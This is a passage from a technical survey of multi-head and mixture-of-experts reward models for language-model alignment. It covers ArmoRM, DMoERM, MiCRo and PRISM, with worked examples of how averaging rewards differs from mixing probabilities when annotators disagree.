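This was an impressive result at the time, since a reward model about forty times larger scored 89.3. Later models have overtaken it, including some without named heads. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 led RewardBench at its release. That model is the same size as ArmoRM and gives a single score. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2026) reports that another Skywork model ranks first on the successor benchmark, RewardBench 2.

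Using routed rather than fixed weights added 4.1 points, mostly in Chat Hard and Reasoning, so the best weighting does depend on the prompt. But RewardBench's categories contain different kinds of prompt, and each pair has only one accepted answer. A router can therefore do well by recognising a maths question or a dangerous request, without representing any disagreement between people. The same is true of HH-RLHF, one of the ten training datasets, because the type of prompt largely indicates the annotator's criterion.

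### One prompt, two sets of weights

Suppose a reward model has one head for clarity and one for creativity, and someone asks for a paragraph about tides for a school newsletter. Response A explains tides plainly, and response B tells the story from the moon's point of view.

| | Clarity | Creativity | Score with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Score with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
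| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

A scores higher under the first weighting and B under the second, although the heads' scores are the same. If w is the weight on clarity, A's score minus B's is 0.9w − 0.5, so A scores higher when w is above 5/9, or about 0.56.

Named heads let a developer read this calculation. If B wins, the table shows that creativity decided the result, and someone who thinks a newsletter should put clarity first can change the weight. With a single score, the developer would see only that B scored higher.

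Now suppose half of the annotators weight clarity at 0.7 and the other half at 0.3, and everyone labels consistently, so the labels split evenly between A and B. A router that takes only the prompt as input must use the same w for all of them, and the Bradley-Terry loss on this pair is lowest at w = 5/9, where both responses score 0.63. The model then predicts that every annotator is indifferent, although each has a clear preference. This error occurs even though the heads are accurate, because the router's input does not identify the annotator.

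The list of heads is also fixed. If some readers prefer B because it's funny and no head tracks humour, no choice of weights can represent their reason. Adding a humour head requires humour ratings, and *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) names the cost of such labels as one of two main limits of multi-attribute reward models. The other is that the attribute scores are opaque, so a developer can see that the clarity score was 0.9 but not why.

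Even the weights can be hard to interpret. The model's documentation page, also by Wang and colleagues, shows the three largest coefficients for a request for synonyms of "beautiful". The largest, 0.20, is for a head trained on ratings of code complexity. The next is −0.11 for verbosity, negative because of the length correction, followed by 0.08 for instruction-following. It is not obvious why code complexity should matter most for a vocabulary question. One possible reason is that several heads give similar scores, so the router can reach much the same ranking with different combinations of them.

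### Whether the heads match their names

An audit of ArmoRM published online examined the 19 heads separately. It concluded that the model had clearly learned something for each head, but that only one head validly predicted human choices on ordinary preference data. The evidence for both conclusions is weaker than they suggest.

For the first claim, the auditor trained a linear classifier for each head to predict from the backbone's output whether the head's score was above or below its median. The classifiers were right 74% to 92% of the time. But each head is itself a linear function of that output, so a linear classifier should be able to recover its score almost by construction. Accuracy probably wasn't higher because the auditor first compressed the output from 4,096 numbers to 50. As the auditor concedes, the test can't show that the "honesty" head measures honesty.

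The evidence for the second claim is how often each head scored the preferred response higher. The table shows results for five heads on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF and on pairs built from HelpSteer2, where people rated each response on the five qualities the heads score. In the last column, the two responses in each pair differ by at least two points on the named quality and by at most one on the others.

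| Head | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer2, overall preference | HelpSteer2, mainly this quality differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |

A helpfulness head could be wrong more often than right on the auditor's HH-RLHF sample and still work properly. The dataset pools pairs labelled for helpfulness with pairs labelled for harmlessness, and the auditor took the first 800 pairs instead of a random sample, so most or all of them may come from one part. If an annotator judging harmlessness chose a polite refusal over a detailed answer, a good helpfulness head should disagree with the label.

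The audit's count of valid heads is also unreliable. A head had to reach 65% accuracy to count as valid, and only one reached it on HH-RLHF. The summary describes the other 18 as no better than chance, but some scored about 60%, which is well above chance for 800 pairs. The auditor counted 18 of the 19 heads as valid on the overall HelpSteer2 pairs, although four of the five heads in the table scored below 65% on those pairs.

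Some of the head names in the audit may also be wrong. It reports results for heads called "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness", but Wang and colleagues list no such heads in the model's documentation. Its results for "safety" and "honesty" may therefore belong to other heads. The labels of the five heads in the table are more trustworthy, because they match the names of HelpSteer's attributes and the verbosity head behaves as expected. However, HelpSteer2 closely resembles the data these five heads were trained on, so it is a fairly easy test.

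The audit's most useful result for someone building a reward model is that the heads overlap. Across 1,600 responses, the helpfulness and correctness scores had a rank correlation of 0.94, and 25 of the 171 pairs of heads had correlations above 0.7. Two heads that rank responses almost identically can't capture much conflict between their attributes, whatever weights the router gives them.

It is also hard to trace a head's score further back into the network. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) ranked each layer's components by how much they appeared to add to the reward, then by how much the reward changed when they were swapped between preferred and rejected responses. For ArmoRM the two rankings were essentially unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.03, so a component that seems to contribute a lot to the reward may not be the one that determines it. Nadaf used the plain average of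 the 19 heads as the reward, ignoring the router, so the result doesn't exactly describe ArmoRM's actual score.

### Experts for tasks and for qualities

DMoERM, Quan's reward model, places quality experts inside task experts. A small classifier assigns the prompt to one of five tasks: writing, role-play, factual questions, questions of opinion, or small talk. Only that task's reward model then runs, with all of its quality experts. The role-play model has six, including experts for empathy and conversational sense. Each quality expert is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a network without changing its original weights.

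Quan trained each task's model in three stages:

1. Fine-tune a general reward model on 60% of the task's preference pairs.
2. Train one adapter per quality. The labels came from Ernie Bot, a commercial chatbot, which judged each pair twice with the order reversed. Quan kept only the pairs on which it gave the same answer both times.
3. Freeze the experts and train a small network on the other 40% of the pairs to combine them.

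The combining network takes the experts' internal vectors as input, rather than their scores. This may capture interactions between qualities, but developers can no longer inspect the final reward as a weighted sum of scores, as they can with ArmoRM.

On role-play, accuracy on human labels was 56% after the first stage and peaked at 68% after the third. The quality experts matched Ernie Bot's labels 80% to 86% of the time, but this is little evidence of how well they match human judgements. Across all tasks, DMoERM matched human preferences 6 to 8 percentage points more often than the alternatives, which included a single reward model and groups of models trained on the same data with different random seeds. A version without the task classifier was second most accurate, so much of the gain seems to come from the division into qualities. But the alternatives had no quality labels from Ernie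 Bot, so some of the gain may come from the chatbot's judgements rather than the structure of the experts.

Two people labelled each item in Quan's dataset and agreed 74% of the time. When they disagreed, they talked until they reached a consensus, and only the consensus went into training. This is sensible if one of them made a mistake, but if they had different tastes, it removes the disagreement that experts representing different people would need to learn from.

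Quan also used the role-play model to improve a policy, both by reinforcement learning and by generating many responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. A larger reward model scored the results. At the same distance from the original policy, DMoERM's choices scored higher than those of the other combinations of reward models. With more than 8,000 responses to choose from, the other combinations showed signs of overoptimisation, in which the larger model's scores fall while the reward being optimised keeps rising. DMoERM stayed stable up to 60,000 responses. No people rated the results, and the larger model may share some of DMoERM's errors because Quan had fine-tuned it on the same kind of preference data.

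Labelling the qualities with Ernie Bot cost about $3,000, and training the model for one task took about eight times as long as training an ordinary reward model of the same size. Having people label the qualities may add little cost, because annotators spend most of their time reading. Judging the qualities before the overall preference slowed them by only about 10% and raised their agreement by 5 percentage points.

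### Routing among separate reward models

Experts can also be complete reward models, with a router that picks one. Namgoong, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism*, compared this with placing the experts inside a single network. They treated five preference datasets as five domains and tested three designs:

- MoRE puts several expert blocks near the end of one small language model. An internal router activates two of them, and a final layer turns their combined output into one score.
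- RODOS trains a separate reward model for each domain, and an external router chooses one from the prompt.
- ARLISS does the same with adapters on one shared model, which it swaps as needed.

| Design | Parameters (millions) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One large model | 435 | 69.7% |
| One smaller model | 185 | 69.5% |
| MoRE | 207 | 69.6% |
| RODOS | 1,110 | 70.0% |
| ARLISS | 197 | 69.8% |

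Namgoong and colleagues generally regard differences below two percentage points as statistically similar, and by that standard the average scores of all five designs are similar. They stress that MoRE and ARLISS are less than half the size of the large model, but the plain smaller model is even smaller and does almost as well. Two of the datasets could not distinguish the designs, since every model scored about 50% on one and over 99% on the other.

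Separate models make it easier to add a domain. With RODOS, a builder trains one new reward model and retrains the router, leaving the other reward models unchanged. The router takes longer to train because it learns from every domain's prompts. One pass through its training data took 2,426 seconds, compared with 235 seconds for the smallest domain's reward model.

The choice of domains also limits what the experts can separate. In this experiment, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels counted as one domain, so the same expert learned both.

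BayesianRouter, by Wu and Lu, chooses among reward models that other developers have trained. Wu and Lu use it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a numerical reward. The policy generates two responses, the router picks one of four reward models to label the better one, and the policy trains on that label. Only one reward model has to run per pair, whereas a majority vote requires running all four.

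The router learns in two phases. Before policy training, Wu and Lu ran all four reward models on about 50,000 pairs with human labels and recorded which models agreed with each label. They then trained a small language model to turn a prompt and both responses into a vector h, and learned a vector wₙ for each reward model n such that h · wₙ is high where that model tends to be right. Unlike ArmoRM's router, this one takes the responses as input as well as the prompt, because a reward model's reliability depends on the responses being compared.

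During policy training, the router keeps a normal distribution over each wₙ, initially centred on the vector from the earlier phase. For every pair, it samples each wₙ from its distribution and uses the reward model with the highest h · wₙ. This method, Thompson sampling, usually picks the model that looks best but still tries the others when the estimates are uncertain. An earlier router, LASER, used a different rule to choose one reward model for each batch of prompts. Wu and Lu found that it often settled on a single model after a few batches.

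The table compares the trained policies. The first two columns show how often GPT-4 preferred their responses to those of the untrained policy, and the other two show accuracy on maths problems and exam questions.

| Source of preference labels | AlpacaEval-2 | Chat-Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single reward model for each test | 61.9 | 64.8 | 74.5 | 57.0 |
| Majority vote of all four | 60.8 | 63.4 | 74.2 | 56.7 |
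| LASER | 60.5 | 62.4 | 74.0 | 56.4 |
| BayesianRouter | 63.2 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 57.4 |

BayesianRouter comes first on all four, though its lead over the best single model is at most 1.4 points. The best single model is a demanding baseline, since a developer wouldn't know in advance which one it would be. But a more direct test of the routing suggests a smaller benefit. Wu and Lu replayed 2,939 human-labelled pairs from RewardBench 2, leaving out those that all four reward models got wrong. BayesianRouter's choices gave the correct label 88.2% of the time, compared with 87.7% for always using the best single model.

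The feedback during policy training is also questionable. It rises as the policy's DPO loss falls, and the loss is low when the policy already favours the response the reward model chose. A reward model that merely agreed with the policy would therefore look reliable. Wu and Lu reply that such a model would not stay ahead for long, because labels from the other reward models keep changing the policy.

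The more basic problem for conflicting preferences is that the first phase counts a reward model as correct when it matches the human label. If two people would choose different responses, the router learns to favor the reward model that agrees with whichever person labeled the pair.

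## Experts learned from unlabelled preference pairs

Named experts need separate labels for every attribute or task, and the builder has to fix the list in advance. Builders can avoid both requirements by attaching several new heads to a backbone, training them together on ordinary preference pairs, and letting training determine what each head scores. The pairs are called unlabelled because they record which response won, but not who judged it or by what standard. Builders use two losses with nearly identical formulas, but when the router takes only the prompt as input, one of them always reduces to a single score per response.

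### Averaging rewards and mixing probabilities

Let mₖ be the margin that head k gives to a labelled pair, and gₖ the router's weight on that head. Averaging rewards combines the margins first and then turns the result into a probability:

loss = −log σ(Σₖ gₖ mₖ)

Mixing probabilities turns each margin into a probability first and then averages the probabilities:

loss = −log Σₖ gₖ σ(mₖ)

Suppose two heads have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and give answer A margins of 2 and −4 over answer B. The average margin is 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4, so a model that averages rewards predicts a 40% chance that an annotator prefers A. The heads' separate probabilities are 88% and 2%, so a model that mixes probabilities predicts 54%. Averaging rewards lets the second head's large margin outweigh the first head's smaller one. When probabilities are mixed, an even larger margin for B from the second head would barely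 change the prediction, because that head already gives B a 98% chance.

If the router reads only the prompt x, the averaged reward Σₖ gₖ(x) rₖ(x, y) depends on the prompt and the response y and on nothing else. A single reward model could return the same number. When the heads are linear, with coefficients wₖ on the backbone's features h(x, y), this is easy to see:

Σₖ gₖ(x) rₖ(x, y) = (Σₖ gₖ(x) wₖ) · h(x, y)

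The right side is one linear head whose coefficients change with the prompt. This flexibility can help, as it did for ArmoRM's router on RewardBench, but the result is still a single Bradley-Terry model, so it averages over people like any other such model.

*PrefMoE* is a recent example from control tasks. Its router takes as input a summary of the recorded segment of states and actions being scored. Every expert contributes to the reward at each step, and the model combines the step rewards into one score per segment. A Bradley-Terry formula converts the scores of two segments into a preference probability. The experts are meant to specialise in different unstated criteria, which may well make the model more robust to inconsistent labels. But the model predicts the same probability for every annotator who compares the same two segments.

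When the router receives context, the same response can have one averaged score for a reader who wants clarity and another for a reader who wants creativity.

A builder can also train with one formula and score with the other. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, train by mixing probabilities but compute the final reward as the weighted average of the heads' scores. This is practical because mixing probabilities gives a probability for a pair but no score for a single response. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* defines its combined reward as log Σₖ gₖ exp(rₖ), which leans towards the expert that scores the response highest. Both methods again give each response one number. In the example with margins of 2 and −4, the averaged reward ranks B first, although the mixture trained on the labels would predict that most people prefer A.

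### Three groups in a cycle

The clearest case for mixing probabilities has three groups of equal size that rank three answers consistently.

| Group's ranking | a or b? | b or c? | c or a? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a | b | a |
| b, c, a | b | b | c |
| c, a, b | a | c | c |

If two thirds of people prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a, a single-score model would need a margin of ln 2, about 0.69, on each pair to predict these shares. But the margins r(a) − r(b), r(b) − r(c) and r(c) − r(a) always add up to zero, so they cannot all equal ln 2. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the model's lowest possible average loss is ln 2, or 0.693 per label, which it reaches by scoring all three answers equally and predicting 50% every time. An average of the rewards from several heads is also a single score, so it has the same minimum loss.

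A mixture can give each group its own head and each head a weight of one third. If every head puts neighbouring answers in its ranking 5 points apart, the mixture predicts 66.2% on each pair. As the gaps grow, the prediction approaches two thirds and the loss approaches 0.637, the entropy of a two-thirds split. No model can reach a lower loss without information about who is labelling.

These shares determine the groups if each person labels consistently. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three majority preferences, so all three majorities can reach two thirds only if everyone holds one of the three rankings in the table and each ranking is held by a third of the people. If the majorities were 60%, many different mixes of rankings would fit.

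The mixture's advantage disappears if the dataset contains only one of the three pairs, because a single-score model can set that pair's margin to 0.69 and predict two thirds exactly. Most language-model datasets have one pair per prompt, so a flexible enough single-score model could match every observed share. If a mixture predicts such data better, the gain must come from connections between prompts in the backbone's features or from the extra flexibility of several heads and a router.

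Wang, Mu and colleagues found plausible gains from learning experts from unlabelled preference pairs. On pairs of Reddit answers, a single head got 70.7% right and an ordinary mixture of five heads got 72.9%. On a sample from preference-700K, a large collection of pairs from several public datasets, a single head got 83.5% and a mixture of 20 heads got 84.8%. These gains in accuracy don't show that any head represents a group of people.

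### How each label moves the heads

Training changes each head according to the derivative of the loss with respect to that head's margin. When the model averages rewards, a label pulls head k's margin upwards with strength

gₖ (1 − σ(M)), where M = Σⱼ gⱼ mⱼ

The factor in brackets is the same for all heads, so each label pushes them all in the same direction, and only the router's weights make their updates differ. With equal weights and linear heads, plain gradient descent gives every head the same update, so the differences between them stay as they were at random initialisation.

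When the model mixes probabilities, the pull is

qₖ (1 − σ(mₖ)), where qₖ = gₖ σ(mₖ) / Σⱼ gⱼ σ(mⱼ)

The quantity qₖ, head k's responsibility for the label, is the probability by Bayes' rule that head k produced the label, if one head produces each label as the model assumes. The other factor is 1 minus head k's own probability for the label. A head that gives the label a low probability has low responsibility for it but a large second factor, so its pull could be strong or weak.

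The table gives both cases for two heads with equal weights.

| Margins of the two heads | Averaging: pull on each head | Mixing: pull on the agreeing head | Mixing: pull on the dissenting head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −1 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 2 and −4 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

When two heads have margins of 2 and −1, mixing their probabilities pulls the disagreeing head towards the label almost twice as hard as the agreeing one. Training therefore corrects a head that disagrees mildly, as it would a single model. When the margins are 2 and −4, mixing barely moves the disagreeing head, while averaging pulls it harder than it did at −1.

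Wang, Mu and colleagues say the mixed loss helps because it gives each expert its own gradient instead of broadcasting one signal to all of them. This is correct, but separate gradients don't always drive experts apart. The pull on expert k is gₖ σ(mₖ)(1 − σ(mₖ)), divided by the mixture's probability for the label, where gₖ is the expert's weight and mₖ is its margin. The product σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) is largest at a margin of zero and falls off equally on both sides. With equal weights, the expert whose margin is closer to zero therefore always gets the stronger pull, whether or not it agrees with the label. An expert that disagrees with the label avoids a strong pull towards it only if its margin is already far from zero. The loss therefore keeps experts separated once they are far apart, but something else has to start the separation.

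Repeated labels on one divided pair cannot start it. Suppose a share p of annotators prefer A and the mixture predicts P. Averaged over all their labels, the pull of head k towards A is

gₖ σ(mₖ)(1 − σ(mₖ)) × [p/P − (1 − p)/(1 − P)]

The term in square brackets is the same for every head, so all heads move in the same direction until P equals p, and then they all stop. If the labels for a pair are evenly split, two heads with margins of zero fit them exactly as well as two heads with margins of 4 and −4. The gradient is zero in both cases, so training favours neither, just as the data in the crowds example couldn't be used to tell a lukewarm crowd from a divided one.

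Only random starting values, unequal router weights, and the way different pairs act on the same features can make the heads begin to separate. Two training runs with different random seeds could well divide the same labels differently.

The loss also trains the router. If the weights come from a softmax, each label moves gₖ towards the responsibility qₖ. With margins of 2 and −1, the responsibilities are 0.77 and 0.23, so the label shifts weight from the head with the negative margin to the head with the positive one. If another annotator gives the opposite label on the same prompt, the weight shifts back, because the router's input doesn't identify the annotator.

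*Mix- and MoE-DPO* takes the view that minimising the mixed loss directly leads to very unstable gradients. Its method alternates between two steps:

1. Compute every head's responsibility for every label, with the heads and weights held fixed.
2. Hold the responsibilities fixed. Train each head on its own Bradley-Terry loss, weighting each label by the head's responsibility for it, and train the router to predict the responsibilities from the input.

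For a static mixture, the router's update in the second step is simple: each new weight is the head's average responsibility over the dataset. The justification for alternating is an inequality that holds for any set of non-negative numbers qₖ that sum to one:

log Σₖ gₖ σ(mₖ) ≥ Σₖ qₖ log(gₖ σ(mₖ) / qₖ)

The two sides are equal when the qₖ are the responsibilities, so the first step makes the bound exact. The second step then raises the bound, so the fit to the labels cannot get worse if the builder carries out both steps fully.

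Right after the alternating method's first step, each head's gradient is qₖ (1 − σ(mₖ)), the same as under the mixed loss. Any extra stability must therefore come from keeping the responsibilities fixed over several updates. Both methods also start from the same random heads. If the heads are nearly equal at the start, their responsibilities are too, and the alternating method provides no more information than the direct method about who belongs in which group.

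### A mixture with a prompt router

The first stage of *MiCRo* is the best-documented attempt to learn such experts for language-model preferences. Its backbone is GRM-Llama3.2-3B, an existing reward model with 3 billion parameters, which stays frozen. The researchers trained linear heads on top of it, along with a small router that has 128 hidden units and takes the prompt as input. Training took at most four hours on four workstation GPUs. A second stage then adjusts the router with a few examples that state a criterion.

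The training loss mixes probabilities and adds a penalty, averaged over prompts:

0.5 × Σₖ gₖ log gₖ

The penalty is meant to stop one head from taking over, and it is lowest when all weights are equal. With ten heads, it is −1.15 for even weights and 0 when one head has all the weight, so sending a prompt to a single head adds 1.15 to the loss. Turning a coin-flip prediction into a certain and correct one subtracts only 0.69. Dividing the weight evenly among five of the ten heads adds 0.35, which better predictions can offset. The router may therefore learn to favour one group of similar heads over another, but picking out an individual head is unlikely to lower the total loss. When Wang, Mu and colleagues retrained the model on Reddit data, the weights on the heads stayed almost exactly even.

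The mixture's hidden groups are meant to represent subpopulations of annotators. In the experiments, however, the hidden variable is the criterion, because of how the researchers built the labels.

### Building conflicting labels

The first source was *HelpSteer2* (2024), in which people rated responses on five attributes from 0 to 4. Its published guidelines define each point on the scale. A 2 for correctness, for example, means that the response mixes correct and incorrect information.

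For each attribute, the *MiCRo* researchers treated the higher-rated response as preferred and dropped ties. If answer A is rated higher for correctness and answer B for verbosity, the pair yields one label favouring A and one favouring B. For the first stage, they pooled the labels from all five attributes without giving the model the attribute behind each label. They excluded training pairs on which all the attributes agreed. This left about 23,500 training labels, with more than three times as many from helpfulness as from complexity.

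The second source was the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) dataset. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built it for *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* to test whether a model takes a stated criterion into account. They argue that most preference labels are what Amartya Sen called non-basic value judgements, which are not supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor.

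Each RPR item has one prompt, two responses and two criteria, and the preferred response changes with the criterion. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Its first criterion favours verified facts about nutrition and history, and its second favours a discussion of the economic effect on the food industry. In an earlier dataset with stated contexts, a model could often guess the label without reading the context. In RPR, a model that ignores the criterion gets exactly half of the labels right if the test includes both labels of every pair.

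The dataset has more than 20,000 such labelled examples. Pitis and colleagues say they generated it with GPT-4 Turbo, although *MiCRo* calls it human-labelled. Their series of prompts was meant to produce judgements that people would agree with, and they accepted that this would make the preference rather easy to judge once the criterion is known. RPR is therefore a clean test of whether heads can separate criteria, but it contains no disagreement between people, and its conflicts are more clear-cut than most real ones.

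The first-stage experiment used nine of RPR's attributes and about 5,800 training labels. Each RPR pair has two opposing criteria with one label each, but often only one of the criteria is among the nine, so the pair appears with only one label. This probably explains why a single head averaged 66% accuracy in the test, when it could average no more than 50% on the full set of paired labels.

### Ten heads and two camps

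After training the model on RPR, the researchers tested each of the ten heads separately on each attribute. The table shows the percentage of test pairs each head ranked correctly for six of the nine attributes, with similar heads next to each other.

| Head | Clarity | Scientific rigour | Factual accuracy | Creativity | Storytelling | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91 | 90 | 96 | 19 | 21 | 39 |
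| 4 | 100 | 95 | 96 | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| 10 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 26 | 28 | 29 |
| 9 | 92 | 89 | 87 | 46 | 51 | 94 |
| 1 | 9 | 13 | 8 | 86 | 86 | 89 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 71 | 78 | 70 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 13 | 71 | 85 | 90 |
| 6 | 21 | 12 | 17 | 79 | 86 | 94 |
| 7 | 38 | 23 | 34 | 86 | 88 | 96 |
| 8 | 28 | 21 | 31 | 90 | 88 | 95 |
| Single model | 47 | 33 | 42 | 68 | 84 | 88 |

Heads 3, 4 and 10 favour clear, rigorous and accurate answers, while six others favour creative and funny ones. Head 9 is the only real exception, since it does well on both rigour and humour. The two groups have strongly opposed preferences. Head 2 picks the less accurate answer in 96% of the accuracy pairs, so it distinguishes accurate from inaccurate answers as well as a head that picks the more accurate one equally often.

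The single model sits between the camps but closer to the creative one, which may be because more of the training labels were for creative qualities. Creativity, storytelling, linguistic creativity and humour accounted for 3,318 labels (62%), while clarity, rigour and accuracy accounted for 2,017 (38%). This imbalance could also explain the sizes of the camps. If the router has to keep its weights nearly even, a mixture can represent a 62/38 split only by having more heads on one side, and six out of ten is close to that split. The number of heads in a camp would then reflect how many labels of that kind were in the dataset, not how many different preferences there are.

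*MiCRo* summarises such tests by taking the best head's score on each attribute's test pairs. The next table compares the averages of these scores across methods. The ensemble has as many heads as the mixtures, but trains each one with its own Bradley-Terry loss. The static mixture, which follows an earlier method called MaxMin-RLHF, has no prompt router, and its figures here are calculated from the relative gains that the researchers report.

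| Model | RPR | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single head | 65.9% | 76.3% |
| Ensemble, best heads | 76.3% | 74.4% |
| Static mixture, best heads | about 87% | about 80% |
| Mixture with prompt router, best heads | 92.1% | 81.1% |

Most of the improvement over the ensemble comes from mixing probabilities, and the prompt router adds less. With a larger, 8-billion-parameter backbone, the best heads of the mixture with a prompt router averaged 90.0% on RPR, compared with 62.2% for a single head, but the researchers report no ensemble results at that size.

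Choosing heads by their test scores slightly inflates the averages through luck. If ten heads guessed at random on the 53 clarity pairs, the best would score about 61%, so luck cannot explain a head that got all of them right. The larger problem is that reaching 92.1% in practice requires knowing which attribute each user cares about and which head scores that attribute best, and a deployed model wouldn't have that information.

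The best-head score can also be high when heads are merely opposites. If the only heads were head 1 and a copy with every choice reversed, taking the better one for each attribute would give an average of 81%, so a single contrast between creative and rigorous answers accounts for much of the reported success. Heads 4, 8 and 9 together reach 91.9%, and the other seven add only 0.2 points. Yet training with five heads instead of ten gave worse results on RPR. Extra heads may help training find the useful few, even if a builder could remove them afterwards. The researchers suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated.

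On HelpSteer2, which people rated, the heads are much less sharply divided. Of the five heads, three do best on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and two on complexity and verbosity. But the two that favour long, complex answers still rank 64% to 66% of the helpfulness pairs correctly. Ratings of real answers apparently don't contain the near-perfect reversals that GPT-4 Turbo wrote into RPR.

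### The lower bound on a single model

The theoretical argument for the mixture is a theorem that a single Bradley-Terry model has an irreducible error when the population contains different groups. Suppose there are K groups, and each accounts for at least a share ρ of the labels on every prompt. Let pₖ be the probability that group k prefers the first response in a pair. The theorem gives a lower bound on the average loss of any single Bradley-Terry model:

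loss ≥ 2ρK × V + H

For each prompt, every group has an average pₖ over the pairs of responses. V is the variance of this average across groups, averaged over prompts. H is the uncertainty that would remain in each label if the model knew the labeller's group.

The proof, in Appendix A of *MiCRo*, has four steps, in which s is the model's predicted probability for a pair:

1. Split the loss into H and the average divergence of s from each pₖ, which is the extra loss from predicting s when the true probability is pₖ.
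2. Average s and pₖ over the response pairs for each prompt. Because the divergence is convex, this can only make it smaller.
3. Apply Pinsker's inequality, by which the divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities.
4. Replace each group's share with ρ, and use the fact that the mean squared distance of K numbers from any single number is at least their variance.

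The proof doesn't use the Bradley-Terry formula. It requires only that s is the same for all groups once the prompt and the pair are fixed. The mixture's own prediction, Σₖ gₖ(x) σ(mₖ), is also one number per prompt and pair. Substituting it for s leaves every line of the proof valid, so the same lower bound applies to the mixture. The error is irreducible because the model has no information about who is labelling, and adding heads doesn't change that.

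The bound is also weaker than it appears. The setup assumes that the two responses are independent samples from the same language model, so neither position in the pair has an advantage on average, and the average of pₖ is exactly 1/2 for every group. V is therefore zero, and the theorem reduces to loss ≥ H, which is true of any predictor. Omitting the second step repairs the proof. V then becomes the variance of pₖ across groups on each pair, averaged over pairs, which is positive whenever groups disagree. The repaired bound still applies to both single models and mixtures.

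The three groups in a cycle can serve as a check. On each pair, two groups have a probability of 1 and the third has a probability of 0, so the variance is 2/9. H is zero because each group is perfectly consistent. With ρ = 1/3 and K = 3, the repaired bound is 4/9.

| Model or bound | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Single score, or any average of rewards without context | 0.693 |
| Mixture of three heads without context | 0.637 |
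| Repaired lower bound for both | 0.444 |
| Three heads and a router that knows the group | approaches 0 |

The mixture beats the single score here mainly because the router is given the labeller's group. The advantage identified by the theorem, that a mixture can represent a cycle and a single score cannot, lowers the loss by about 0.06 per label. Adding the group information lowers it by another 0.637. With that information, averaging rewards would do just as well, since the router could give all the weight to the right group's head and both losses would become −log σ(mₖ) for that head.

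## Telling disagreement apart from uncertainty

When labels on a pair split evenly, a mixture can fit them equally well with two opposed heads or two indifferent ones. The developer needs to know which fit describes the annotators. Suppose half of the annotators want a short condolence letter and half want a long one, and each would choose the same way again. The developer should then find out which kind the user wants. If the responses are packing lists with the same items in a different order, most annotators may not care, and the two scores should be equal. Annotators may also split because they are guessing, as when one of two proofs has an error too subtle for them to find. The developer then needs a judge who can check proofs, because a head for the annotators who chose the faulty proof would only preserve their guesses.

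### A mean and a spread for each expert

In *PRISM*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) try to separate disagreement from uncertainty inside the reward model. Each expert models a response's score as a normal distribution and predicts its mean and standard deviation. Conflicting preferences should show up as different means across experts. A large standard deviation should signal uncertainty, which the paper describes as low-conviction judgement caused by ambiguity or lack of expertise. Small heads on the frozen 3-billion-parameter backbone that *MiCRo* used produce both outputs, and a sigmoid keeps every standard deviation between 0.3 and 5.

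The difference between an expert's scores for A and B is then also normal. Its mean is the margin m, and its variance is s_A² + s_B², where s_A and s_B are the two spreads. PRISM needs the average of the Bradley-Terry probability over this distribution, which has no exact formula, so Zhou and colleagues use an approximation due to MacKay:

P(A preferred to B) ≈ σ(m / S), with S = √(1 + (π/8)(s_A² + s_B²))

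A larger spread increases S, which moves the probability towards 50% and shrinks the gradient. If one expert is trained alone, the gradient on its margin from a label has size (1 − P)/S, where P is the probability the expert gave to that label. The table shows an expert whose mean score is 2 points higher for A than for B.

| Spread of both responses | S | Probability of A | Pull from a label for A | Pull from a label for B |
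|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 87% | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 4.54 | 61% | 0.09 | 0.13 |

When an expert is uncertain, its large spread removes most of the effect of a label that disagrees with it but hardly changes the effect of one that agrees. Zhou and colleagues call this a reliability gate.

In the first training stage, the experts learn together from preference pairs without a router, and the loss averages their probabilities with equal weight. Each expert's pull is therefore also multiplied by its responsibility for the label, a factor the paper's gradient proof leaves out. Suppose a label favours A, one expert has a margin of 2 and a spread of 0.3, and a second expert has a margin of −2. Raising the second expert's spread from 0.3 to 5 increases its responsibility from 13% to 31%, because it gives the label a higher probability. Its pull still falls, but only from 0.11 to 0.04. Averaging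 the probabilities already weakens the dissenting expert's pull, so the spread adds less protection than the calculation for a single expert suggests.

### What makes the spread grow

Zhou and colleagues also derive how a label changes the spread. Gradient descent increases the spread when the expert's margin has the wrong sign for the label, which they describe as the expert admitting ignorance, and decreases it when the sign is right. Averaged over all labels on a pair, the spread of a single expert that favours A grows when the expert's probability for A is higher than the share of labels for A, and shrinks when it is lower.

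This corrects overconfidence regardless of why people gave the contrary labels. A label from someone who firmly prefers B increases the spread as much as a label from someone who guessed B. The labels on one pair also determine only the ratio m/S, so an expert that predicts 60% for A can fit the pair equally well with a margin of 0.42 and spreads of 0.3 or with a margin of 1.84 and spreads of 5.

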